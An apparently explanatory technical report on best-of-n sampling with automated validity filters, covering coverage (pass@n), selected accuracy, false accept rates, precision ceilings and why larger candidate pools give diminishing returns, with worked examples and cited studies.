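# Diminishing returns from larger candidate pools in best-of-n sampling with automated validity filters

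## Drawing many candidates, filtering them and keeping one

Best-of-n sampling draws several outputs from a language model for the same task and keeps one, to get better answers without changing the model. It works because the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore yield two different programs, one right and one wrong. A model that solves a problem one time in five will usually solve it at least once in twenty runs. Someone still has to find a correct output, and an automated check that takes little compute often helps by discarding outputs that fail it.

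Two OpenAI papers from 2021 are the usual starting points. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues drew 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, scored them with a second trained model and returned the highest-scoring one. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues measured a code-writing model by pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k generated programs passes the tests. They credit the metric to 2019 work by Kulal and colleagues.

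### A pool of twenty programs

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses a programming problem called Backspace as an illustration. The problem gives two strings, s and t. A typist goes through s one character at a time but may press Backspace instead of typing any character. Backspace deletes the last remaining typed character, if there is one. The program must decide whether the typist can end up with t. The problem statement includes an example test of four string pairs and their correct answers. The longer tests that determine whether a program passes are hidden.

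Suppose a model writes 20 programs for Backspace (the counts that follow are invented). Each program is a *candidate*, one output drawn from the model for a given task, and 20 is the *pool size*, n. Some papers write N, K or k instead. A script runs all 20 on the four example pairs, and six programs get every pair right. The script is a *validity filter*, an automated check that accepts or rejects each candidate separately, and the six programs are the *survivors*. *Selection* means choosing one survivor to submit as the answer, without knowing which candidates are correct.

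A program that prints YES exactly when s ends in t gets all four pairs right, but it doesn't solve the problem. The typist can get "a" from "abc" by typing a, typing b and then pressing Backspace, even though "abc" does not end in "a". Suppose two of the six survivors use this shortcut and the other four are correct.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong | 2 | 14 | 16 |
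| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The *solve rate*, p, is the probability that a single candidate for a given task is correct, estimated from this pool as 4/20, or 0.2. The *true accept rate* is the probability that the filter accepts a correct candidate, here 4/4. The *false accept rate*, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one, here 2/16, or 0.125. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here 4/6.

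The rate f is the fraction of wrong candidates that pass the filter, which differs from the fraction of survivors that are wrong (2/6 in this pool). The gap between them widens on harder tasks. On a problem where only one candidate in 20 is correct, the same filter, with f still at 0.125, lets through about 2.4 wrong programs for each correct one, and precision drops to about 0.3.

Published papers add to the confusion by using terms differently. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calls f the false positive rate. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) compares models by how often a program that passed the basic tests is correct, which is precision. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses "precision" for how well one can identify the correct samples in a collection, which is a question about selection.

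### Coverage and selection

*Coverage*, also called pass@n, is the share of tasks on which at least one of n candidates is correct. *Selected accuracy* is the share of tasks on which the submitted candidate is correct, with no submission counted as a failure. Li and colleagues write n@k for the share of problems solved with n submissions chosen from k samples, so their k is the pool size, called n above. In their notation, selected accuracy is 1@k, and coverage is k@k because every candidate is submitted. Their own contest setting allows ten submissions per problem, or 10@k.

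Estimating coverage by drawing one pool of the wanted size per task and checking for a success gives a noisy answer. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number N of candidates, count the correct ones, c, and ask what fraction of all possible pools of size n would have missed every one of them:

coverage at n = average over tasks of 1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the Backspace pool, with N = 20 and c = 4, a pool of five has coverage 1 − 4,368/15,504, or about 0.72. Chen and colleagues also point out that coverage is the score of an oracle, a selector with prior knowledge of the tests. Someone using a code-completion tool has no such oracle and wants to see one suggestion.

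The distance between the two measures follows from an identity that Iyengar puts at the head of his analysis:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

Coverage is the probability, averaged over tasks, that the pool contains a correct candidate. Selected accuracy equals coverage multiplied by the probability that the selector picks a correct candidate from a pool that contains one. This holds for any model and filter, because a correct submission has to come from a pool that contains a correct candidate. If several candidates are correct, selecting any of them counts. For example, if the pools for 80 of 100 tasks contain a correct program and the selector finds one on 60 of those 80, selected accuracy is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Selected accuracy can never exceed coverage, and the two are equal when there is a single candidate and no filter.

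Filtering a finished pool cannot change coverage, because it adds no candidates. It can change only the chance of selecting a correct candidate. Rejecting wrong candidates raises that chance, but rejecting the only correct one reduces it to zero. Enlarging the pool can raise coverage and never lowers it, but does not guarantee better selection. If the submission is chosen at random from the candidates that pass the filter, and the filter sometimes accepts wrong ones, selected accuracy levels off at a limit, the *precision ceiling*, however large n becomes.

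Red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to see whether it will produce harmful output, uses a measure similar to coverage. The *attack success rate at n* is the share of harmful test requests for which at least one of n attempts is judged successful. It is defined like pass@n, but a high value is bad for the developer. The judge is usually automated, and any attempts it wrongly accepts are counted as successes.

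### Three kinds of filter

Filters differ in how much of correctness they test.

**Form-only filters** check whether a program parses, runs without crashing and differs from the other candidates. Almost every correct program passes these checks, but so do many wrong ones, so the true accept rate is close to 1 and f can be high. The ends-in-t shortcut, for example, parses and runs.

Duplicate removal fits awkwardly among these filters because its verdict on one candidate depends on the others. It can also make a correct pick less likely. In the Backspace pool, the four correct survivors give the same output as each other on every valid input, and the two shortcut programs also match each other. Merging programs that behave alike leaves one correct program and one wrong one, so a random pick succeeds half the time instead of four times in six. Li and colleagues still had a good reason to group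 programs by behaviour, because they had only ten submissions and ten versions of the same program would have wasted nine of them.

Some filters check part of correctness. They include a few unit tests, each pairing an input with the expected output, and a model judge, which is a language model prompted to decide whether a candidate is right. The example tests in contest problems removed roughly 99% of the programs that Li and colleagues sampled, and on about 10% of problems no program passed. But the pools held up to a million programs, so tens of thousands could pass for a single problem, leaving most of the choice still to be made.

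Some filters check correctness itself. A proof checker verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean and accepts only valid proofs, so the false positive rate f is zero. Stroebl and colleagues call this an oracle verifier and reserve "imperfect" for unit tests and model judges. An oracle may still reject good candidates, for instance by running out of time, but they regard that as the lesser problem because one can keep drawing until a correct candidate passes. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so if someone translated the original problem into Lean badly, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

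Whether a filter fully tests correctness depends on the task as well as on the check. A compile check is enough if the task only requires code that compiles. Unit tests are harder to classify because many coding benchmarks define a correct program as one that passes their test suite. The suite therefore has no false accepts within the benchmark, but it covers only part of correctness when a user wants a program that also works on untested inputs.

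### Choosing among survivors

The simplest rule is to pick an accepted candidate at random. Iyengar analyses this rule and, as this report does, counts it as a failure when no candidate is accepted. Another rule is to take the first accepted candidate. If the draws are independent, their order is unrelated to which are correct, so for a given maximum n the first accepted candidate is as likely to be correct as a random one. Taking the first can require fewer draws, because a program that draws one candidate at a time can stop as soon as one is accepted. Chen and colleagues use this rule on problems that come with three public examples, drawing up to 1,000 programs and evaluating the first that passes all three.

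Another approach uses a *scorer*, a program or model that gives each candidate a number, and submits the candidate with the highest score. One example is the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained, which takes a problem and a solution and outputs a probability that the solution is correct. They labelled its training solutions only by whether the final answer was right, so some solutions labelled correct contained faulty reasoning. The model that generates the candidates can also be the scorer. Chen and colleagues also rank programs by the average log-probability that the generating model gave to their tokens.

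Stroebl and colleagues distinguish ranking, which compares candidates with one another, from filtering, which checks each candidate against a standard. They acknowledge that people call both "verifiers" and that the boundary is blurry. Adding a cut-off to a scorer turns it into a filter, but a plain pass/fail filter doesn't rank the candidates that pass.

Another way to choose a candidate is to take the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method for reasoning problems, sampling many lines of reasoning and comparing only their final answers. The method needs neither a filter nor a scorer, but it does need answers that a program can compare. Numbers are easy to compare, but two programs can differ in every line and still do the same thing. Li and colleagues therefore trained a model to write extra test inputs,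 ran the surviving programs on them and grouped those whose outputs agreed. They then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. They suggest that this order worked best because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave alike. In the Backspace pool, such a vote always picks a correct program, by four to two, but it would always have picked a wrong one if five candidates had used the shortcut.

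Combining scoring with voting is common too. Cobbe and colleagues also choose the final answer by a vote among the top-scoring solutions, and Brown and colleagues test a vote that weights each candidate by its score from a reward model, a scorer trained on human preferences.

### The equal-quality assumption

Choosing among the surviving candidates is worthwhile only if they differ enough in quality. Under the *equal-quality assumption*, every survivor is equally likely to be correct, or equally good, regardless of its task, score or pool size.

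Within one pool, the assumption means that no observable feature of the six Backspace survivors favours one over another. This is weaker than believing that all six are correct. Someone can give each survivor a 4/6 chance of being correct and still hold that a random pick is as good as any other. The assumption fails if a visible feature, such as a score, the program's length or agreement with the other survivors, shifts those odds. A random pick is then less accurate than a rule that makes good use of that feature.

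Applied across tasks, the assumption means that a survivor is equally likely to be correct whether the problem is easy or hard, and whether the pool holds five candidates or 5,000. This can fail even when the within-pool version holds. With f fixed at 0.125, survivors were right two times in three on Backspace and about three times in ten on the harder problem. An average precision over both would be too low for Backspace and too high for the harder problem. Iyengar's formula for random selection assumes only the within-pool version. It treats candidates for the same task as independent draws with common accept rates, but the solve rate and the accept rates may vary from task to task.

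The assumption is convenient because it lets people report "passed the filter" as the result without reading the surviving candidates, writing a second test suite or building a scorer. They can also put success rates from different tasks and pool sizes in one table. Brown and colleagues make the assumption explicitly for tasks with proof checkers or unit tests, where they write that "precision is handled automatically", but they also warn that software tests can misjudge candidates. With a proof checker, it is sound to assume that the surviving candidates are correct. Assuming that survivors are equally good is less safe, since two valid proofs or two correct programs can differ considerably in how easy they are to read.

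## Why each extra candidate adds less, even with perfect selection

Suppose a selector always finds the best candidate in the pool. Each extra candidate still adds less, on average, than the one before it, because it helps only if it beats everything already there. By symmetry, the last of 101 independent draws has a 1 in 101 chance of being the best (ignoring ties), however quality varies. Let F(x) be the probability that a single candidate's quality is x or lower. Adding one candidate to a pool of n then raises the expected quality of the best by

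gain from the next draw = ∫ F(x)^n (1 − F(x)) dx

The expression inside the integral is the chance that all n existing candidates fall at or below x while the new one lands above it. F(x) is never more than 1, so a larger n can only make that chance smaller. The argument holds for any distribution with a finite average. Each candidate takes about as much compute to generate as the last, so choosing n means trading reward against compute, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes.

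How quickly the gain shrinks depends on the task. Some tasks have better and worse answers, and others have only right and wrong ones.

### The best of n when quality comes in degrees

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) gives a formula for the expected best of n that works for any distribution. Describe each candidate by its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1 that is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The chance that all n candidates fall at or below u is u^n, so the percentile of the best one has density n·u^(n−1). If Q(u) is the quality found at percentile u, then

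expected best of n = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The average percentile of the best candidate is n/(n + 1), which is about the 91st percentile for ten candidates, the 99th for 100 and the 99.9th for 1,000. *The power of selection* (2022) uses a similar rule of thumb, which places the best of n candidates roughly at the level a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n, because on average one candidate in the pool exceeds that level. The gain from expanding a pool from 100 to 1,000 candidates therefore depends on how much better a 1-in-1,000 candidate is than a 1-in-100 candidate.

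The gain from each extra candidate differs greatly across the three quality distributions below. In the Pareto column, a candidate's quality exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of 1 or more.

| Pool size n | Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.91 | 2.95 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.99 | 6.29 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.999 | 13.5 |

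If quality is normally distributed, going from one candidate to ten raises the expected quality of the best candidate by 1.54 standard deviations. The next 90 candidates add 0.97 in total, and the 900 after that add 0.73. The 101st candidate alone adds about 0.004.

The normal column has no simple exact formula, so its values come from numerical integration. Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate them to within about 0.02 by taking the normal value whose cumulative probability is 0.5264^(1/n). A cruder approximation, √(2 ln n), shows the growth rate but gives 3.72 at n = 1,000, which is too high. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) subtracts a correction, (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n)), which lowers that figure to 3.12, a little too low for the average. Growth is very slow with or without the correction. Doubling √(2 ln n) requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

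When quality is bounded, the bound limits how much further draws can add. In the uniform column, the best of ten is already at 0.91, so further draws can add at most 0.09. With heavy-tailed quality, by contrast, rare candidates can be far better than any seen so far. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the Pareto figure by a little over two, so later tenfold increases add more than earlier ones. Each single draw still adds less than the one before, because the figure grows only as the cube root of n.

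These columns represent three general types. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses a classical theorem under which the rescaled maximum of many draws can converge to only three families of distribution. Light-tailed distributions such as the normal lead to one family, heavy-tailed ones to another, and bounded ones such as the beta to the third. Which type describes a given model's output on a given task must be determined empirically, and a small pool provides little evidence because it contains few extreme candidates.

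Best-of-n can require far more candidates when responses are long. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) models a response's quality as the average over m independently drawn parts. Good and bad parts largely cancel out, so most responses have nearly the same quality, and the number of candidates needed for a fixed gain ε over the average grows exponentially in mε².

For example, suppose a response has 100 parts, each good half the time. Fewer than one response in three million will have 75 or more good parts. Drawing each part twice and keeping the better version gives 75 good parts on average. But this requires a way to score each part separately, and the parts must not depend on one another, as the lines of a program usually do.

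### A scorer that only partly tracks quality

The figures so far assume that the selector sees quality itself, but a real scorer tracks it imperfectly. Suppose score and quality are jointly normal with correlation r, and rescale both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

quality = r × score + noise

where the noise averages zero and is independent of the score. Picking the highest-scoring candidate gets the full expected maximum of the score, but it does nothing for the noise, which still averages zero. The expected gain in quality is therefore r times the expected maximum.

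At r = 0.5, a pool of 100 candidates gains 1.25 standard deviations and a pool of 1,000 gains 1.62. Raising r to 0.7 with 100 candidates gains 1.76, so the better scorer helps more than sampling ten times as many candidates. Matching that gain with the old scorer would take roughly 2,600 candidates.

The noisy scorer also falls further behind a perfect one as the pool grows. The shortfall is (1 − r) times the expected maximum, so at r = 0.5 it rises from 1.25 to 1.62 along with the gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) proves a related result for a simplified linear model. Under its conditions, lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses improves on the plain scorer by at least a constant times √(ln n).

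Joint normality is a strong assumption because it makes expected quality rise linearly with the score, even at the highest scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) drops this assumption and replaces Q(u) in the integral above with the expected quality of a candidate at score percentile u. Rescaling the scores without changing their order therefore doesn't affect the result, and one large labelled pool is enough to estimate the result for every smaller n. If expected quality drops among the very highest scores, a larger pool can lead to a worse choice.

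### Right-or-wrong tasks with one solve rate

When answers are simply right or wrong, quality is 1 or 0 and the expected best of n is just coverage. All n independent candidates are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, so

coverage at n = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The next draw helps only if it succeeds after the first n have all failed, which happens with probability p(1 − p)^n. The general integral at the start gives the same answer because F(x) = 1 − p for x between 0 and 1.

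If the solve rate is 0.2, ten candidates give coverage of 0.89 and twenty give 0.99. With perfect selection, the accuracy of the selected candidate equals coverage. The 11th candidate adds 2.1 percentage points to both, and the 21st adds only 0.2.

A late candidate helps most on tasks that are hard but not nearly impossible. On an easy task, an earlier candidate has probably succeeded already, and on a nearly impossible one, the new candidate will probably fail too. The gain from one more candidate after n earlier ones, p(1 − p)^n, is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), so the 100th candidate helps most on a task with a 1% solve rate, where it adds 0.37 percentage points to the chance of success. No task can gain more than that, so the 100th candidate can't add more than 0.37 points to coverage on any benchmark.

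For a single task, the chance of failing falls exponentially as the number of candidates, n, grows. Halving it always takes the same number of extra draws, about three if p, the chance that a draw is correct, is 0.2 and 69 if p is 0.01. This exponential rate depends on perfect selection. Yano and colleagues show that when the system submits the top-scoring candidate and the scores of correct and wrong candidates are normally distributed, the chance of a wrong submission falls only roughly as a power of n, even where accuracy tends to 1.

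### Why the average solve rate is misleading

Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so coverage is an average over different values of p:

coverage at n = 1 − average of (1 − p)^n

It is tempting to put the average solve rate into the single-task formula instead, but doing so gives too high a figure. For n of 2 or more, (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p, meaning that its graph curves upward. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average:

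average of (1 − p)^n ≥ (1 − average p)^n

The real miss rate is therefore at least as high as the one calculated from the average solve rate, and the two are equal only if all tasks have the same solve rate. In an extreme case, a model might solve half of a benchmark's tasks on 54% of attempts and never solve the rest. Its average solve rate would be 27%, but its coverage could never exceed 50%.

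Iyengar gives a real example with the same average. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, solves problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten draws would give coverage of 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%. Using the measured solve rate of each problem, coverage is 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The other 84 make up 66% of the set, so after ten draws, more draws can add little coverage from these easier problems.

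Very large pools still solve most of those 44 problems. Brown and colleagues, using the same model and benchmark, measured coverage of 82.9% at 100 draws and 98.4% at 10,000. The 90 draws after the tenth added about 22 points, or about 0.25 points each. The 9,900 draws after the hundredth added about 15 points, or less than 0.002 points each.

Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible output some probability would, in principle, reach full coverage with unlimited samples. Within any practical budget, some tasks may behave as if p were zero. They tested eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and none solved a single problem from the programming benchmark CodeContests in 10,000 draws per problem.

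### How hard tasks produce a power law

A standard way to model the spread of solve rates is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). Its average is α/(α + β), and a small α puts many tasks near p = 0. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^n just replaces β with β + n, so the integral for the average miss rate has an exact answer, which *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) writes as a finite product:

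miss rate at n = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next draw fails on a task where all earlier draws failed. After i failures, the chance of success is α/(α + β + i), which falls as i grows. It falls because repeated failure is evidence that the task is hard, not because the model gets worse at it.

The power law follows from the same factors. Each one equals 1 − α/(α + β + i), whose logarithm is close to −α/i when i is large. The logarithms sum to roughly −α ln n, so the product shrinks in proportion to n^(−α). For large n, the product is approximately Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × n^(−α), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers.

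*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured how much solve rates vary between problems in the same MATH data. A beta distribution with that spread and a mean of 27% has α of about 0.29 and β of about 0.79.

| Draws per problem | Coverage if every problem had p = 0.27 | Coverage from the beta distribution | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 59% | 61% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 79% | 83% |
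| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 94% | 98% |

The beta distribution uses only two parameters and comes within about four points each time. Under it, the chance that the next draw solves a problem falls from 27% at the start to 2.6% after ten failures and about 0.3% after 100. Under the power law, halving the miss rate requires multiplying the number of draws by 2^(1/α), or about eleven here.

Brown and colleagues fitted the logarithm of coverage with a power of n, a·n^b, before researchers could explain the curve. The formula fit most of their models and tasks well, but it fit poorly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs. The good fits were odd because the miss rate on each single task should fall exponentially.

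Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) resolved the puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They confirmed the exponential fall on individual MATH problems and traced the power law to a heavy tail of tasks with tiny solve rates. As n grows, the model solves the easier tasks and the average comes to depend on ever harder ones. They also proved that, under mild conditions, coverage follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of solve rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1). The rest of the distribution affects the early part of the curve but not the exponent.

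The power law disappears without that tail. Attack success rates follow curves of the same form, and Schaeffer and colleagues point to one model whose curve rose faster than any power law because attackers broke through on every test prompt within the sampling budget. Similarly, for any fixed set of tasks that the model can solve at all, the miss rate falls exponentially again once n is large enough that only the task with the smallest solve rate still matters. That may be why measured coverage on the 128 MATH problems overtakes the beta prediction by the 10,000th draw.

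Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that heavy tails appear partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to pursue results that form a neat power law.

It is risky to predict results for large pools by extending a straight line from small ones. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that coverage estimates at different n reuse the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and that the final power law may not be visible in a small pool. If the miss rate is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly, a line through the early points follows the large term, even though the small one determines the miss rate in large pools.

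They instead fit a beta distribution to the number of successes on each task and calculate coverage from that. They also draw more samples for the hardest tasks, since solve rates of 0.25 and 0.75 give almost the same coverage at large n. With 10,000 draws in total across a benchmark, they predicted the coverage measured with 10,000 draws per task much more accurately than earlier methods did.

### How much repeated draws say about a benchmark average

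Extra candidates per task also have diminishing returns for measuring a model's average solve rate. If the first of two candidates for a randomly chosen task is correct, the task is probably easy, so the second is more likely to be correct too. The correlation between the two results, ρ, is the variance of the solve rate p across tasks divided by s(1 − s), where s is the average solve rate. It is positive whenever solve rates differ between tasks, even if the draws for each task are independent.

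Bay and Yearick apply a correction from survey sampling, where statisticians have long known that interviewing five people in one household tells them less than interviewing one person in each of five. For estimating the average, n draws on one task are worth as much as

effective number of samples = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

draws on separate, randomly chosen tasks. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. Bay and Yearick estimated ρ at between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama models on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ten thousand draws on one problem were therefore worth only about two draws on separate problems.

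For the MATH example, with s = 0.27 and ρ = 0.48, one draw on each of 128 problems estimates the average with a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. Ten draws per problem reduce it to 2.9, and unlimited draws would reduce it only to 2.7. One draw on each of 256 problems gives a standard error of 2.8 points with a fifth as many draws as ten per problem on 128. These figures assume the problems are a sample from a larger population of interest. If only those 128 problems matter, more draws per problem keep improving the estimate.

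The effective number limits only the precision of that average. It doesn't cap coverage, which rose from 61% to 98% on these problems while the effective number rose only from 1.9 to 2.1. It also doesn't measure how well a selector works, because ρ depends only on how often candidates are correct. On the same pools, with the same ρ, a perfect selector would reach 98% and a random one would stay at 27%.

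## What a pass/fail filter changes in theory

A random pick from an unfiltered pool is no more accurate than a single draw. A filter can raise that accuracy, but only by accepting correct candidates more often than wrong ones. Some checks that take little compute test only the form of an output, so they don't favor correct candidates. They can still matter a great deal when a scorer determines the final choice.

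### Filters that test only form

Suppose a program can use a model's answers only if they are valid JSON, a standard text format for data. A share v of the answers is valid, and their content is on average no better or worse than that of the rest. The valid answers are then a random sample of the pool, so n draws are equivalent to about vn draws from a model that always produces valid JSON.

A filter that rejects candidates regardless of their quality lowers the expected best quality only modestly in a large pool, because it grows slowly with pool size. If quality is normally distributed, rejecting 90% of 1,000 candidates lowers the expected best from 3.24 to 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. In a pool of ten, the same filter leaves one survivor on average and none 35% of the time.

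That drop is the filter's fault only if the rejected answers were usable. If they would have crashed the program that reads them, the model had produced only about 100 usable candidates in the first place. But if nobody needed the format, the filter wasted nine-tenths of the sampling.

A form-only filter helps most when the scorer would otherwise favour invalid candidates. Suppose 10% of answers break off at a length limit, and the scorer favours long answers, so these score two standard deviations higher on average. In a pool of 100, the best of the ten broken answers scores about 3.54 and the best of the 90 complete ones about 2.47, so the top-scoring answer is usually broken. This becomes more likely as the pool grows. Removing the broken answers loses little, since the best of 90 complete answers is nearly as good as the best of 100.

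### Filtering before or after ranking

The filter can run before or after ranking. If the scorer rates each candidate separately, removing some candidates doesn't change the order of the others. Filtering the pool and taking the top-ranked survivor therefore returns the same candidate as ranking the whole pool and taking the first one that passes, provided both methods break ties the same way.

Filtering first and ranking first can require very different amounts of computation. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, 10% of them would pass, and passing is unrelated to the score. Filtering first takes 1,000 checks and about 100 scorings. Ranking first takes 1,000 scorings and about ten checks, working down from the top until a candidate passes. It therefore makes sense to run a parser before a large reward model, but to run an hour-long test suite after a fast scorer. If failing candidates tend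 to score higher, ranking first takes more checks.

Database researchers have long worked on a similar problem. *Approximate Top-k Retrieval from Hidden Relations* (2010) describes it as finding the query plan with the lowest total running time when some of the query's conditions are slow to evaluate.

The order of filtering and selection matters when candidates affect each other's chances of being selected. A majority vote over the whole pool can produce a different winner from a vote among only the candidates that pass the filter. The result can also differ if someone ranks the candidates first, checks only the top few, and stops even if none pass.

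### The success formula

A filter that tests correctness, but makes mistakes, needs a different analysis because its survivors are no longer a random sample. Let t be the true accept rate, and suppose that the candidates for a task are independent draws. With probability a = tp, a candidate is correct and the filter accepts it. With probability f(1 − p), it is wrong and the filter accepts it anyway. The total chance of acceptance is

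s = a + f(1 − p)

and the filter rejects the candidate with probability 1 − s.

Since the first survivor is as likely to be correct as a random one, it is enough to work out how often the first is correct. The kth candidate is the first survivor, and correct, if the filter rejects the k − 1 candidates before it and then accepts a correct one. The probability of this is (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding these probabilities for k from 1 to n gives a geometric series with the sum

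selected accuracy at n = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and a/s is the precision.

Iyengar derives the formula in a way that also covers pools drawn from several models. He gives each candidate a random arrival time u between 0 and 1 and submits the earliest one that the filter accepts. A candidate that arrives at time u has probability a(1 − su)^(n−1) of being correct and submitted, since the filter must accept it and reject every earlier candidate. Averaging over u and summing over the n candidates gives the same formula. With several models, each candidate has its own a and s.

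Independence holds when the model answers the same prompt afresh each time. It fails if the model sees its earlier attempts and revises them.

The table uses a solve rate of 0.2 and a true accept rate of 0.9. With f = 0.1, a is 0.18 and s is 0.26.

| Pool size n | Coverage | Selected accuracy, f = 0 | Selected accuracy, f = 0.05 | Selected accuracy, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
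| 5 | 67% | 63% | 58% | 54% |
| 10 | 89% | 86% | 75% | 66% |
| 20 | 99% | 98% | 81% | 69% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 82% | 69% |

With one candidate, the filter makes results worse because it rejects one correct answer in ten and leaves no other candidate to submit. Submitting a rejected candidate when nothing passes would avoid this. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) includes such a fallback in its analysis of fixed-size batches. The fallback restores the two points lost at n = 1 but adds only 0.1 points at n = 10.

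Starting from ten draws and a false accept rate of f = 0.1, doubling the pool adds 3 points, while halving f adds 9. A stricter filter will often reject more correct candidates too, but the gain here is large enough to offset some of that loss. If halving f also cut the true accept rate from 0.9 to 0.7, ten draws would still give 67%.

*T1* (2025) contains a theorem about a simple case in which the model is right half the time and a noisy scorer gives each candidate 0 or 1. For any pool of two or more candidates, making the scorer less likely to give wrong answers a 1 raises the chance that best-of-n picks a correct answer. The paper uses the theorem to argue for adding a tool-based check that removes incorrect solutions.

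### The precision ceiling

As n grows, the chance that nothing passes disappears and selected accuracy approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. The ceiling is easier to understand as odds, meaning the ratio of correct survivors to wrong ones:

odds at the ceiling = p/(1 − p) × t/f

In the example, the model's own odds are 1 to 4 and t/f is 9, so the odds at the ceiling are 9 to 4, or 69%. Only the ratio of the two accept rates matters. If they are equal, the ceiling is the solve rate. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) note this in *ROC-n-reroll* for any filter whose verdicts are independent of correctness. If a syntax check passes every correct program and half of the wrong ones, it raises the chance that a random pick is correct from 20% to 33%.

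On a task with a solve rate of 0.01, the same filter turns odds of 1 to 99 into 9 to 99, a ceiling of about 8%. A high ceiling requires a very low false accept rate, even on moderately hard tasks. To reach 95% with a solve rate of 0.2 and t = 0.9, the false accept rate f would have to be about 0.012.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the difference between precision and the solve rate the *verifier gain*. In the notation used here it equals

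p(1 − p)(t − f)/s

so it is positive whenever t exceeds f. To test it, they paired each of 12 language models as problem solver with each of the 12 as judge and let the solver try up to ten times per problem. The correlation between predicted and measured gains rose considerably from three attempts to ten, as one would expect of a limit. A correlation shows that the formula ranks the pairs well, not that it predicts the size of each gain.

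A ceiling below 100% also limits how far sampling can make up for a weak model. However many candidates it draws, a weak model with a 69% ceiling will never match a stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues base their case against unlimited resampling mainly on this comparison.

Mixing models can lower the ceiling. Suppose half of a very large pool comes from the model in the table and half from a weaker one with a solve rate of 0.05, and the filter has the same t and f for both. The ceiling for a random pick drops from 69% to 56%, because most of the weaker model's candidates that pass the filter are wrong. Trying all of the stronger model's candidates first, and taking the first that passes, would avoid most of this drop. But on a task the stronger model almost never solves, the other model may be the only source of correct candidates.

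The ceiling for a whole benchmark is the average of the per-task precisions. Pooling all survivors and computing one precision gives a different number. For example, suppose two tasks have solve rates of 0.5 and 0.02, and the filter passes 90% of correct candidates and 10% of incorrect ones. The ceilings are 90% and 16%, which average 53%. Pooled precision is 76%, because the easy task produces more than four times as many survivors as the hard one.

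### Why small pools hide the ceiling

When n is well below 1/f, a fallible filter performs almost as well as one that never accepts a wrong candidate. It loses accuracy only if the pool contains a false accept, and the expected number of false accepts is n × f(1 − p). Iyengar proves that the loss can't exceed that number. At f = 0.1, five draws are too many, since they lower accuracy by 9 points. At f = 0.001, ten draws lower it by at most 1 point.

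The ceiling is hard to predict from results with few candidates. For example, suppose the solve rate is 0.01 and two filters accept every correct candidate, but the first also accepts 0.1% of incorrect candidates and the second accepts 1%. After ten draws, selected accuracy is 9.5% with the first filter and 9.2% with the second, although their ceilings are 91% and 50%.

Labelling individual candidates and estimating p, t and f directly is a better guide than extending the curve. Lu and colleagues note that one round of verification is enough to estimate the verifier gain. But measuring a false accept rate near 0.001 with any precision takes thousands of labelled wrong candidates. Dorner and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result for a scorer with an adjustable cut-off. Unless one knows more about the scorer, accuracy at much larger compute budgets could approach either 0 or 1, whatever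 accuracy one has observed at smaller budgets.

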